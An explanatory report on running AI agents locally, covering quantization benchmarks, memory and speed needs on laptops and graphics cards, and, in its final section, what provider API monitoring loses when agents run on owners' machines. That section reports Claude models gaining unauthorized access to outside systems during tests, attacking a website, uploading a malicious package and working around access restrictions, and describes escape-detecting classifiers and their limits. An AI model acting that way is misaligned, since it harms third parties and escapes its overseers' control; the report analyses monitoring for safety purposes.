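| 16 | 55.6 | 44 | 83.0 | 62.6 | 97.7 |
| 3.0 | 10.1 | 47 | 84.9 | 63.8 | 98.3 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 | 46 | 84.5 | 60.2 | 96.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 33 | 75.7 | 52.4 | 86.0 |

(The 16-bit file also includes the parts that process images and speed up generation.)

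The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit versions scored slightly higher than the original on DeepSWE, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Both versions could still be slightly worse than the original. The 2.5-bit version could be about five points worse on the share of tests passed, or nearly nine points worse on Terminal-Bench. At 2.0 bits, the losses on both benchmarks are larger than chance would easily explain.

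Kim works at Nari Labs, which made the files and ran the tests, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests. The study covers one model, with one attempt at each DeepSWE task. Both agent benchmarks consist of coding and command-line work similar to the calibration sessions, so an agent that handles customers or searches for documents might lose more. Kim also doesn't report how many tool calls failed. For Gemma 4 31B, failed calls nearly doubled at 4 bits while the score barely changed.

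The rival files' scores come from Unsloth's harness, mini-swe-agent, while Kim used Claude Code. Comparing each file with the full-precision score from the same harness helps, but damage that lowers scores in a simpler harness might not do so in one that tolerates more errors. Kim also measured divergence on held-out agent sessions, using the same code for NariQ and for published rival files of similar size. NariQ's 2.0-bit version, ISTA-DASLab's 3.0-bit version and Unsloth's 2.85-bit version all diverge by about 0.028 per token, and they keep 75%, 63% and 72% of their full-precision DeepSWE scores, respectively. Five other rival files with DeepSWE scores diverge by more than 0.04 and keep between 24% and 61%. NariQ's 2.5-bit version diverges by only 0.012, so its good result fits this pattern. This supports the result, though NariQ was designed to minimize the same kind of divergence.

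### Unsloth's files and outside tests

Unsloth gives different parts of the model different precisions, but its files still lose a lot below 3 bits. Kim's reading of its chart gives these figures:

| File | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | Share of 16-bit DeepSWE score (%) | Share of 16-bit Terminal-Bench score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 41.0 | 90 | 94 |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 42.5 | 93 | 96 |
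| Unsloth | 3.47 | 39.0 | 85 | 101 |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 33.0 | 72 | 90 |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 24.5 | 54 | 75 |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 14.5 | 32 | 69 |
| EXL3 | 3.77 | 35.3 | 77 | 93 |
| EXL3 | 2.91 | 11.0 | 24 | 73 |

Unsloth made these measurements, comparing its own files with its competitors'. Still, it advises against using the smallest versions of this model, the 1-bit files, as agents, because they loop, return empty answers and either fail to call tools or keep calling them.

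*Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, August 2026), an outside test of an older set of Unsloth's files, supports the general pattern. The 17 GB 4-bit version matched full precision on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the 2-bit version did noticeably worse. The 2-bit version still did as well as the original on a test of following instructions. The 1-bit versions scored around chance on multiple-choice science questions, and they did worse when given longer to reason because they more often used up their token budget without answering.

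File names can be misleading. Migdał's "2-bit" file takes up 10.7 GB, or about 3.2 bits per weight, because "2-bit" applies to only part of what the file stores. It is therefore closer in size to NariQ's 3.0-bit version than to the 2.0-bit one.

### Ternary models

A ternary model goes further and restricts each weight to −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale. Encoding three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight, which gives the 1.71 listed in *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the page for an earlier ternary model from the company PrismML. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, published in November 2026, describes a 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B and compares it with the company's September release, which was the same size.

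| PrismML's results | 16-bit | September ternary | November ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| τ³-bench | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |

The September model kept 96% of its LiveCodeBench score but solved none of the long tasks in DeepSWE. The November model did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench but solved 27% of DeepSWE. Anyone choosing between them by LiveCodeBench score would have picked the September model. PrismML says it worked on reducing excessive thinking and repetitive loops between the two releases, which may explain much of the improvement.

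If these figures hold up, the November model keeps 90% of the full-precision DeepSWE score in less space than NariQ's 2.0-bit version, which keeps 75%. But the two percentages have different baselines. PrismML's full-precision model solved 30.1% of DeepSWE, compared with 39% in Kim's tests and 40% in Unsloth's, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* lists a score of 42.2%. PrismML and Unsloth both used mini-swe-agent, so the choice of harness doesn't explain the gap. PrismML's settings may have lowered the full-precision model's score more than the ternary model's. No one outside the company seems to have tested the November model yet, so the 90% is best treated as a company's claim for now.

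### More parameters or more bits?

For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at fewer bits usually makes a better agent than a smaller model at more bits, unless quantization has severely degraded the larger one. Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for most model sizes in their 2025 comparison at equal memory. Two newer studies allow comparisons on tool-use tasks, and one of the studies includes models quantized to 2 bits.

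| Tasks | Larger model, fewer bits | Tasks passed (%) | Smaller model, more bits | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | 9B at 4 bits (4.5 GB) | 80.0 | 4B at 16 bits (8 GB) | 69.3 |
| Data engineering | 27B at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 98.7 | 9B at 16 bits (18 GB) | 81.3 |
| Tool use in Polish | 11B at 4 bits (5.5 GB) | 53.7 | 7B at 6 bits (5.5 GB) | 46.3 |
| Tool use in Polish | 11B at 3 bits (4.1 GB) | 71.6 | 7B at 5 bits (4.6 GB) | 52.2 |
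| Tool use in Polish | 11B at 2 bits (2.8 GB) | 4.5 | 7B at 3 bits (2.8 GB) | 46.3 |

(Sizes follow the memory rule. Real files are somewhat larger.)

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* reports the data-engineering results. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher at 4 bits (77.3%) than at 16 bits, so its lower 16-bit score may be partly chance, which weakens the first comparison. The 27-billion-parameter model's lead is much clearer.

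The Polish results come from *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, which gave three models 67 short tasks with five weather tools. The 7-billion-parameter model is a pruned and distilled version of the 11-billion one, so the results also compare quantization with pruning and distillation. Quantization did less damage, since the original passed 71.6% of tasks at 3 bits, while the distilled version passed only 44.8% at 8 bits, despite using more memory. Some of the distilled version's failures were badly formatted calls, but having the harness repair them raised its score only to 56.7%.

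All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. The 11-billion-parameter model failed 64 times at 2 bits, and in 37 of those failures it answered immediately without calling a tool, usually with invented weather. About half of those answers followed an example sentence about the weather in Kraków that appeared in the prompt. The study recommends never running these models as agents below 3 bits. Since NariQ's 2.5-bit version shows no such collapse, the limit probably depends on the quantization method and perhaps on model size.

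A user with about 8 GB for weights could choose either a 27-billion-parameter model at 2.5 bits (8.4 GB) or an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (8 GB, or 8.5 GB with a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights). No published study appears to compare these two options directly on agent tasks. A fair comparison would also be hard, because Unsloth lists no Qwen3.8 model near 8 billion parameters, and an older-generation model would be at a disadvantage.

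The indirect evidence favours the larger model for long coding tasks. NariQ's version solved 41% of DeepSWE, and the ordinary 2.5-bit files from Unsloth and ISTA-DASLab solved 22% and 17%. Qwen3.6 27B, from an earlier generation, scored 13.3% in the results Unsloth lists. To match the worst of the three files, an 8-billion-parameter model would have to beat a 27-billion-parameter one from that generation. That seems unlikely for any current 8-billion-parameter model, although the harnesses differ.

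Much larger models may tolerate even fewer bits. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solves 54.0% of DeepSWE, more than Qwen3.8 27B at full precision. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF* lists Flash-Next's full-precision file at 354 GB, which implies about 177 billion parameters. At 1.5 to 2 bits per weight, the model would take up 33 to 44 GB, less than the 54 GB that the 27-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits. The DeepSWE result is again a maker's claim, and the two models differ in more than size.

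The 8-billion-parameter model is still the safer choice if the only available 2.5-bit file was made with a method untested on agent tasks. It also does less than a third of the arithmetic per token, which makes it attractive for single tool calls and other short jobs it handles reliably.

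## How much hardware does an autonomous agent need?

The compute floor for an autonomous agent is the least hardware on which it completes a given task with a given reliability and within a given time. There is no single floor, because changing any of these conditions moves it. An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop can now usually carry out a small code refactoring in about eight minutes. A long software task requires a model more than three times as large, and a laptop with enough memory for that model may need over an hour per attempt.

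### One refactoring, repeated

*Local models are not there (yet)* (Couch, 2025) describes a test that a coding agent ought to pass almost every time. The agent receives a few lines of R code and has to move them into a helper function. It must find the file that contains the lines, read it, add the helper, and replace the original lines with a call to the helper. A run passes if the agent changes the right file and the project's unit tests still succeed.

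*LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026) repeated the test four months later with newer models. *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (Couch, 2026) tested smaller models in September, all at about 4 bits per weight.

| Date | Model | Runs passed, of 10 | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mistral 3.1 24B, GPT OSS 20B, Qwen 3 14B | 0 each | 0–31 |
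| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.5 35B | 9 each | 55–100 |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 8B | 8 | 44–97 |
| | Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 | 26–88 |
| | Qwen 3.8 4B Distill, Granite 4.2 3B, LFM 2.5 2.6B | 0 each | 0–31 |

Ten runs are too few to show whether Granite 8B is better than Ornith, but they are enough to show that it is better than the three smallest models, because chance would produce a gap of eight passes to none only about once in 1,400 comparisons. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 95% of the time, Couch would need 59 passes in a row. All the runs repeat a single task, so the scores don't rank models in general. Even GPT-5.4 passed only five times with its thinking set to the minimum.

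The zeros from December exaggerate how much changed by April, because they leave out Qwen 3 Coder 30B, which passed seven runs in December. Couch excluded it because it would fit on a 48 GB laptop only after aggressive quantization, and later described it as a dense model that would be too slow. But it is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, and its weights take up about 15 GB at 4 bits. It would have counted as a local model by the standard of the September tests, though the December runs used hosted copies, and a 4-bit copy might have done somewhat worse. The September result is stronger evidence that the minimum model size fell, because a model with 8 billion parameters passed eight runs, while the December models in the table, with 14 to 24 billion, had passed none.

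The three smallest models failed in quite different ways:

- Qwen 3.8 4B Distill never called a tool. It answered each request with a proposed helper function, sometimes in invalid R. Couch had turned its thinking off, because with thinking on it used up its 4,096-token allowance on a short riddle.
- Granite 4.2 3B made 68 calls, but only to read files or update its plan. In most runs it then claimed to have made the change.
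- LFM 2.5 2.6B made 165 calls and did try to edit. It kept confusing `tool-fetch_skill.R` with `tool-fetch-skill.R`, sent malformed arguments, and sometimes created broken files. Two of its runs went on for about 20 minutes.

Size alone probably doesn't explain these failures. Olmedo's mini-coder, a distilled model with 4 billion parameters, solves about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are harder than this refactoring. A model of that size with the right training might well pass Couch's test.

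Granite 8B's eight passes in ten are still far too few for a user to leave it unattended. One of its two failures ran for 59 minutes, filled the context, and left a file that R could not read. The other changed nothing. A harness could detect both failures by checking that the file had changed and running the unit tests, then restore the file and try again. If attempts are independent and the true pass rate is 80%, at least one of two attempts will succeed 96% of the time. Retries can therefore substitute for a better model if the harness can check the result and the user can wait.

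### Will it fit in memory?

The laptop in Couch's April post is a 2024 machine with Apple's M4 Pro chip and 48 GB of memory, which the CPU and GPU share. Suppose its owner wants to run Qwen3.8 27B on tasks like those in DeepSWE, where Kim found a median context of 92,000 tokens.

*Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) reports that the weights of Microsoft's 4-bit version take up about 18 GB. The memory rule gives 13.5 GB, and the difference is presumably due to block scales and parts that Microsoft keeps at higher precision.

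Then there is the memory that grows with the text. For every token it processes, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it consults again for each later token. The software stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The size of the cache is

bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

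Qwen lists 64 layers for the model, but only 16 use full attention, each with four key-value heads of 256 numbers. The other 48 keep a fixed-size summary of the text, however long it gets. With 16-bit numbers, the cache needs 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token. If all 64 layers used full attention, the cache would need four times as much, or 24 GB for a 92,000-token context.

Each total in the table is the sum of the weights, the cache and about 2 GB for other software overhead. Epoch AI uses the same allowance for graphics cards.

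| Context (tokens) | Cache at 16 bits (GB) | Total (GB) | Cache at 8 bits (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| 65,536 | 4.3 | 24.3 | 2.1 | 22.1 |
| 92,000 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 3.0 | 23.0 |
| 262,144 | 17.2 | 37.2 | 8.6 | 28.6 |

So the laptop has plenty of memory for a typical DeepSWE task, and enough for the model's longest standard context if the owner closes other large programs. The totals agree with Meswani's limits for graphics cards, which are up to 64,000 tokens with 24 GB of memory and up to 262,000 with 32 GB or more. The longest context fits in 32 GB only because Microsoft's software compresses the cache.

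A smaller weights file would leave room for a longer context on a 24 GB card. 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*, the page for a 4-bit version of an earlier model with the same layout, lists a context of 262,000 tokens on such a card. That barely fits, since 13.5 GB of weights and an 8-bit cache add up to 22.1 GB.

### Will it finish in time?

A model reads and writes at very different speeds. It can read many tokens of a prompt in parallel, so reading speed depends mostly on how much arithmetic the chip can do. It writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch every active weight from memory. Writing speed therefore has a ceiling:

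tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Couch measured both speeds for two models. Granite 8B's first request, containing the instructions, tool descriptions and task, was 11,195 tokens long. At 307 tokens a second, the model took 36 seconds to process it before producing any output. Gemma 4 26B processed a shorter prompt at 690 tokens a second.

Couch didn't test Qwen3.8 27B, but Granite's speeds allow a rough estimate. Both models are dense, so the work per token should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. On the same laptop, Qwen should therefore read about 91 tokens a second and write about 9.5. For a long task, suppose the agent reads 62,000 of the 92,000 tokens and writes the other 30,000, or about 200 for each of 150 tool calls.

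| | Granite 4.2 8B | Qwen3.8 27B (estimate) | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 8 | 27 | 3.8 |
| Reading (tokens per second) | 307 | 91 | 690 |
| Writing (tokens per second) | 32 | 9.5 | 53 |
| First request of 11,195 tokens | 36 s | 2 min | 16 s |
| Long task: reading | 3 min | 11 min | 1.5 min |
| Long task: writing | 16 min | 53 min | 9 min |

(The times cover only the model's own work. Running tests and builds adds to them, and nothing here implies that all three models would complete the task.)

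These times are underestimates because models slow down as the context fills. Near its context limit, Granite slowed to reading 45 to 75 tokens a second and writing 14 to 21. Qwen3.8 27B should slow down less, since most of its layers do the same amount of work per token however long the text is. But a model that thinks at length before each call will write far more than 200 tokens each time. An attempt could easily take several hours on this laptop, and Kim stopped each attempt after three hours.

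The estimates also assume that the harness reuses the KV cache, so that at each call the model processes only the newest result rather than the whole history. When Couch sent Gemma the same 5,000-token prompt again, the wait before its first word fell from about 7 seconds to 20 milliseconds. Without the cache, over 150 calls with a history growing from 10,000 to 92,000 tokens, the model would have to process about 7.7 million tokens, which would take 23 hours at Qwen's estimated speed.

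EPAM, a software consultancy, found that local agents took in 30 to 300 times as many tokens as they produced. In the largest session, Qwen3.6 35B got into a loop and took in 9.4 million tokens while producing only 32,000.

Reusing the cache conflicts with deleting old history, which generally helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in Rakhsha and colleagues' games. Each cached token depends on all the tokens before it, so when a harness deletes something early in the history, the model has to reread everything after that point. On a laptop, pruning once every 20 calls would take much less computation than pruning after each one.

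The harness also affects how many tokens the model has to process. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka found that Claude Code seemed to use about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's Codex. The extra tokens could nearly double the wait on a laptop, whereas on a hosted model they mainly raise the bill.

### Why a mixture of experts saves time but not storage

The weights of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.8 27B need nearly the same amount of memory, but on Couch's laptop Gemma should be over seven times as fast at reading and more than five times as fast at writing. Gemma is a mixture of experts with only 3.8 billion active parameters, so the chip does less arithmetic and fetches fewer weights for each token, though the laptop must still store every expert.

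Measured speeds for Gemma and Granite show the same thing. Gemma has three times as many parameters as Granite but about half as many active ones, and it processed input 2.2 times as fast. This is why laptop owners tend to prefer mixture-of-experts models with about 30 billion parameters. Raschka reports that models of this kind generate about 40 tokens a second, close to the speed of a hosted model, on a Mac or on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI.

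Looping makes the opposite trade, letting a model do more computation per token without more storage but making it somewhat slower. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 26.4 billion parameters that passes each token through its middle layers three times. It has 3.4 billion active parameters, but the repeats bring the total to 5.4 billion weight reads per token. At 614 GB per second, the bandwidth Thinking Machines Lab assumes in its comparison, the formula gives a maximum of 57 tokens a second for Inkling and 11 for Qwen3.8 27B, both at 16 bits.

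Dense models can recover some of the lost speed through speculative decoding, which Microsoft's software uses. A much smaller model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. The chip then fetches the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each.

A developer can also reduce the amount of fast memory needed by keeping the less-used experts in slower storage. Edge0 (2026), a company that makes models for personal devices, says that its 145-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens a second with a peak memory of 29 GB. The model keeps its most-used experts in graphics memory, about 40 GB of others in ordinary memory, and 48 GB of vocabulary data on disk. Since those 40 GB already exceed the stated peak, the 29 GB must leave out part of the ordinary memory, and a buyer should probably plan for a good deal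 more.

### Phones, laptops and graphics cards in late 2026

**Phones.** A 3-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5 GB of memory at 4 bits, which a modern phone has available. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, that was the smallest size that made single tool calls reliably. All three models of this class failed in Couch's September test, so a phone is currently reasonable for an assistant that sets an alarm or looks something up, but poorly suited to an agent that edits files.

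Edge0's phone model would change this if its reported performance is confirmed. The company reports running a 35-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 18 Pro Max in about 2.5 GB of memory, at more than 37 tokens a second. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 17.5 GB, so most of them must stay in the phone's storage until the model needs them. The company's figures cover speed and memory, and don't establish that the phone can finish a long task.

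**A laptop with 16 GB of memory** can run Granite 8B or the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which needs 7 to 8 GB according to Leanpub's *Preface*, the opening of a book on local coding agents. In Kasnesis and colleagues' home-automation tests, the 12-billion-parameter model was much better at controlling devices than at planning. Kim's 2.5-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B would also fit, at 8.4 GB, but a 16-bit cache for 92,000 tokens would raise the total to 14.4 GB and leave too little for the operating system. An 8-bit cache would bring the total down to 11.4 GB. The model might then complete long tasks that the smaller ones can't, but it would be slow, because rounding the weights doesn't reduce the arithmetic needed to read a prompt.

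Leanpub's *Preface* recommends Gemma 4 26B, which takes up about 15 GB, for everyday use on laptops with 32 GB of memory. Couch's experience supports this, although Couch's laptop has 48 GB. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) gives 32 GB as the minimum for Inkling 2 Mini, which takes up about 20 GB.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 20 November 2026 and reports that it solves 48.2% of DeepSWE, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. In a demonstration, it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes on a 48 GB MacBook Pro with no internet connection. The company also says Inkling averages about nine minutes per task on a general set of tests, compared with more than 38 for Qwen3.8 27B. Faisal notes that these comparisons come from the company and that Hugging Face, which distributes the model, wants further validation.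 If outside tests confirm the DeepSWE score, the minimum hardware for long coding tasks will have dropped from a machine with a good graphics card to a fairly ordinary laptop.

The larger mixture-of-experts models need a laptop with 48 or 64 GB of memory. Raschka reports in *Using Local Coding Agents* that Qwen3.6 35B is a 22 GB download but takes up 30 to 40 GB in use. For an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, 64 GB is about the minimum, since the weights alone take up 40 GB at 4 bits. *Experiences with local models for coding* reports that one such model, Qwen Coder Next, made a working change to a chart within two and a half minutes on a 64 GB M5 Pro. The change needed edits to only one or two files, so the result is evidence more about speed than about long tasks.

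A single 24 GB graphics card runs Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits, and the outside evidence for this setup is better than for Inkling. In Migdał's test, a 17 GB version of the model matched full precision on Terminal-Bench. But Microsoft's 64,000-token limit for such a card is below the median DeepSWE context of 92,000 tokens. On more than half of those tasks, the harness would have to trim the history or the owner would have to compress the model further. A 32 GB card removes this problem.

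The tiers describe what fits and runs at a usable speed. Someone willing to leave an agent working overnight can use a slower machine than someone who wants to watch it work.

### Power and price

The cost of electricity hardly affects the floor. Edge0 gives a typical power draw of about 120 watts for its laptop model. At that rate, a 64-minute attempt would use 0.13 kilowatt-hours, which would cost less than three cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

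Power matters much more on battery. At 120 watts, a 100-watt-hour battery, about the largest in any laptop, would last 50 minutes. When Couch ran Granite 8B with full thinking on a laptop that was plugged in, it drew power faster than it could charge, and Couch had to stop the test. The test finished with less thinking. A machine with enough memory and speed can therefore still lack the power to run a model that reasons at length.

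Local models' performance per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to a study of more than a million real queries summarized in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026). Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The queries were everyday chat and reasoning questions, though, and the gain could be quite different for agents, which can use a lot of energy and achieve nothing when they get stuck in a loop.

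The purchase price is a larger obstacle. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, cost just under $2,500 when Epoch AI studied consumer hardware in August 2025. Gu and Lin's hosted agent cost $2.11 per DeepSWE task, so the same money would have bought almost 1,200 attempts by a stronger model. A developer who runs agents all day could recover the cost of the card within months, but an occasional user would not. Laptop memory is also hard to upgrade because many manufacturers solder it in place, so a buyer who chooses 16 GB to save money usually gives up the larger models for the life of the machine.

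### How far behind is a consumer graphics card?

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This appears to be its most recent estimate for consumer hardware; the date comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

To get this figure, Epoch AI first calculated the largest model each card could hold at 4 bits, which was about 27 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then collected scores for the best open-weight models within those limits and for the best models of any kind. For each measure, it fitted a line to each group's scores by release date and averaged the distance between the two lines.

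| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 |

The three shortest lags are not independent, because the Intelligence Index includes the other two benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Similarly, *how far behind are open models* found that open-weight models of any size trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones.

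The estimate has further problems as a guide to agents. None of the four measures tests whether a model can complete a task with tools. The hardware limit assumes 4-bit weights, while the scores presumably come mostly from models at their original precision. A model also counts as available if it fits on the card, however long it would take to finish a job.

The assumed context of 8,000 tokens is too short for Couch's agent, which used more than that in its first request, but this matters less for newer models. Epoch AI reserved about 7 GB for the cache, based on an older design. In Qwen3.8 27B, that much memory holds about 108,000 tokens at 16 bits.

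Couch's results show that models with similar question-answering scores can differ widely on agentic tasks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4.1 scored 67% on GPQA-Diamond, while the two local models, GPT OSS 20B and Qwen 3 14B, scored 62% and 60%. On the refactoring task, GPT-4.1 passed eight runs in ten and neither local model passed any.

More recent estimates of the lag cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. The best open-weight models are generally far too large for a consumer graphics card, so these figures are better treated as a lower limit on the lag for home users.

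The closest thing to an estimate for agents on consumer hardware is Couch's own experience. In April 2026, Couch judged Gemma 4 26B about as usable for coding as Claude Code had been with Claude Sonnet 4 some ten months earlier. The lag on the refactoring test was similar. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and the first models to match its score, among those Couch counted as local, arrived about a year later. Both lags fall towards the long end of Epoch AI's range. But they rest on one person's work and one easy task, and the second would be considerably shorter if it counted Qwen 3 Coder 30B, which was only one pass behind GPT-4.1 in December.

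## What does monitoring through a central API lose when agents run locally?

When an agent runs on its owner's machine, no provider has a record of what it does or any way to stop it. Anyone can already use a local agent for single tool calls and small code changes. Local agents can partly handle long software tasks, but most harder work still goes through a company's servers. The loss of safety is hard to estimate because the figures that providers publish don't show what share of misuse they catch.

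### What a provider can see and do

Programs send requests to a hosted model and receive its output through an API (application programming interface). In API monitoring, the provider inspects this traffic. The provider can learn a lot about an agent this way, because the harness usually sends the whole history with every call. In the library repair, the provider would receive the task, the failing tests, the bad edit and the rollback while the agent was still working.

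The provider can link requests to an account, and link accounts to each other by payment method, network address or timing. It can run classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests, and its investigators can look for patterns over weeks of traffic. It can then suspend an account or change the model for everyone. A classifier can also act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors the company's own tests for models trying to escape the test environment. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

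*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of overseeing models in operation and finds that major providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. The ratings cover whether the technology exists, not how well it works, and they assume that whoever operates the model cooperates. The paper distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends requests and the fine-tuner who modifies it. API monitoring works because the deployer and the user are different parties, so the deployer can watch the user. When someone runs a model on their own laptop, they are both deployer and user, and they may be the fine-tuner as well.

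### Two influence campaigns

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two covert campaigns. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind them. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, prepare pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments.

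Monitoring the traffic let OpenAI learn about more than the AI-generated material. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. The reports described the research centre, much of whose published work came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian operation.

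Monitoring may not have caught the campaigns early. The Iranian articles that OpenAI identified span about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, though the dates don't show when the operators began using ChatGPT or when OpenAI first noticed them. A model on a laptop can also improve an article or write a short comment, since neither task requires tool calls or a long plan, and OpenAI would have no record of a campaign run that way.

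A provider's record can be incomplete even when every model involved is hosted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. The February 2026 report of the same title adds that such groups may use different models at different points in their work.

### Searching a model's own records

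Providers also use their records to find harmful actions that nobody asked for. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model attacked a real company's website in four runs and another uploaded a malicious software package.

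Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found three incidents and initially missed a fourth. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search left out another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. One of those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January.

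Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The first search missed the January incident because it never examined the right transcript, so better classifiers wouldn't have helped. They can't help with a local agent either, because the agent's transcripts never reach the provider.

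Most of these transcripts came from tests and training, so the search doesn't show how well Anthropic monitors its customers. The same is true of the milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), where Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. If a local agent did the same, its owner might never notice, and nobody else would have a transcript to check.

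### How much does monitoring catch?

The detection rate is the share of all misuse that a provider catches:

detection rate = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed)

Providers can count the cases they catch, but they don't know how many they miss. OpenAI's reports of banned campaigns are therefore not enough to calculate a detection rate.

Anthropic does publish a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that a classifier wrongly flags. It is below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). A low rate doesn't show that the classifier catches most attempts, or that most of the requests it flags are attempts. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. In a million requests,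 it would catch 90 attempts and flag about 1,000 legitimate requests, so more than 90% of flagged requests would be legitimate. That is a good reason to look for patterns across many requests before banning anyone.

A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by planting known examples in its own traffic. Anthropic's wider search happened to be such a test and found all four known incidents, but four cases are far too few to establish a detection rate.

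Without a detection rate, the cost of local operation is unknown too. If a fifth of misuse moved to local models and providers had been catching half of it, a tenth of all misuse would go from caught to uncaught. If they had been catching only one case in twenty, the loss would be 1%. (This ignores people whom monitoring deters from trying.)

### Noticing distillation

A developer monitoring its API can also notice someone using its model's outputs to train another model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

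| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

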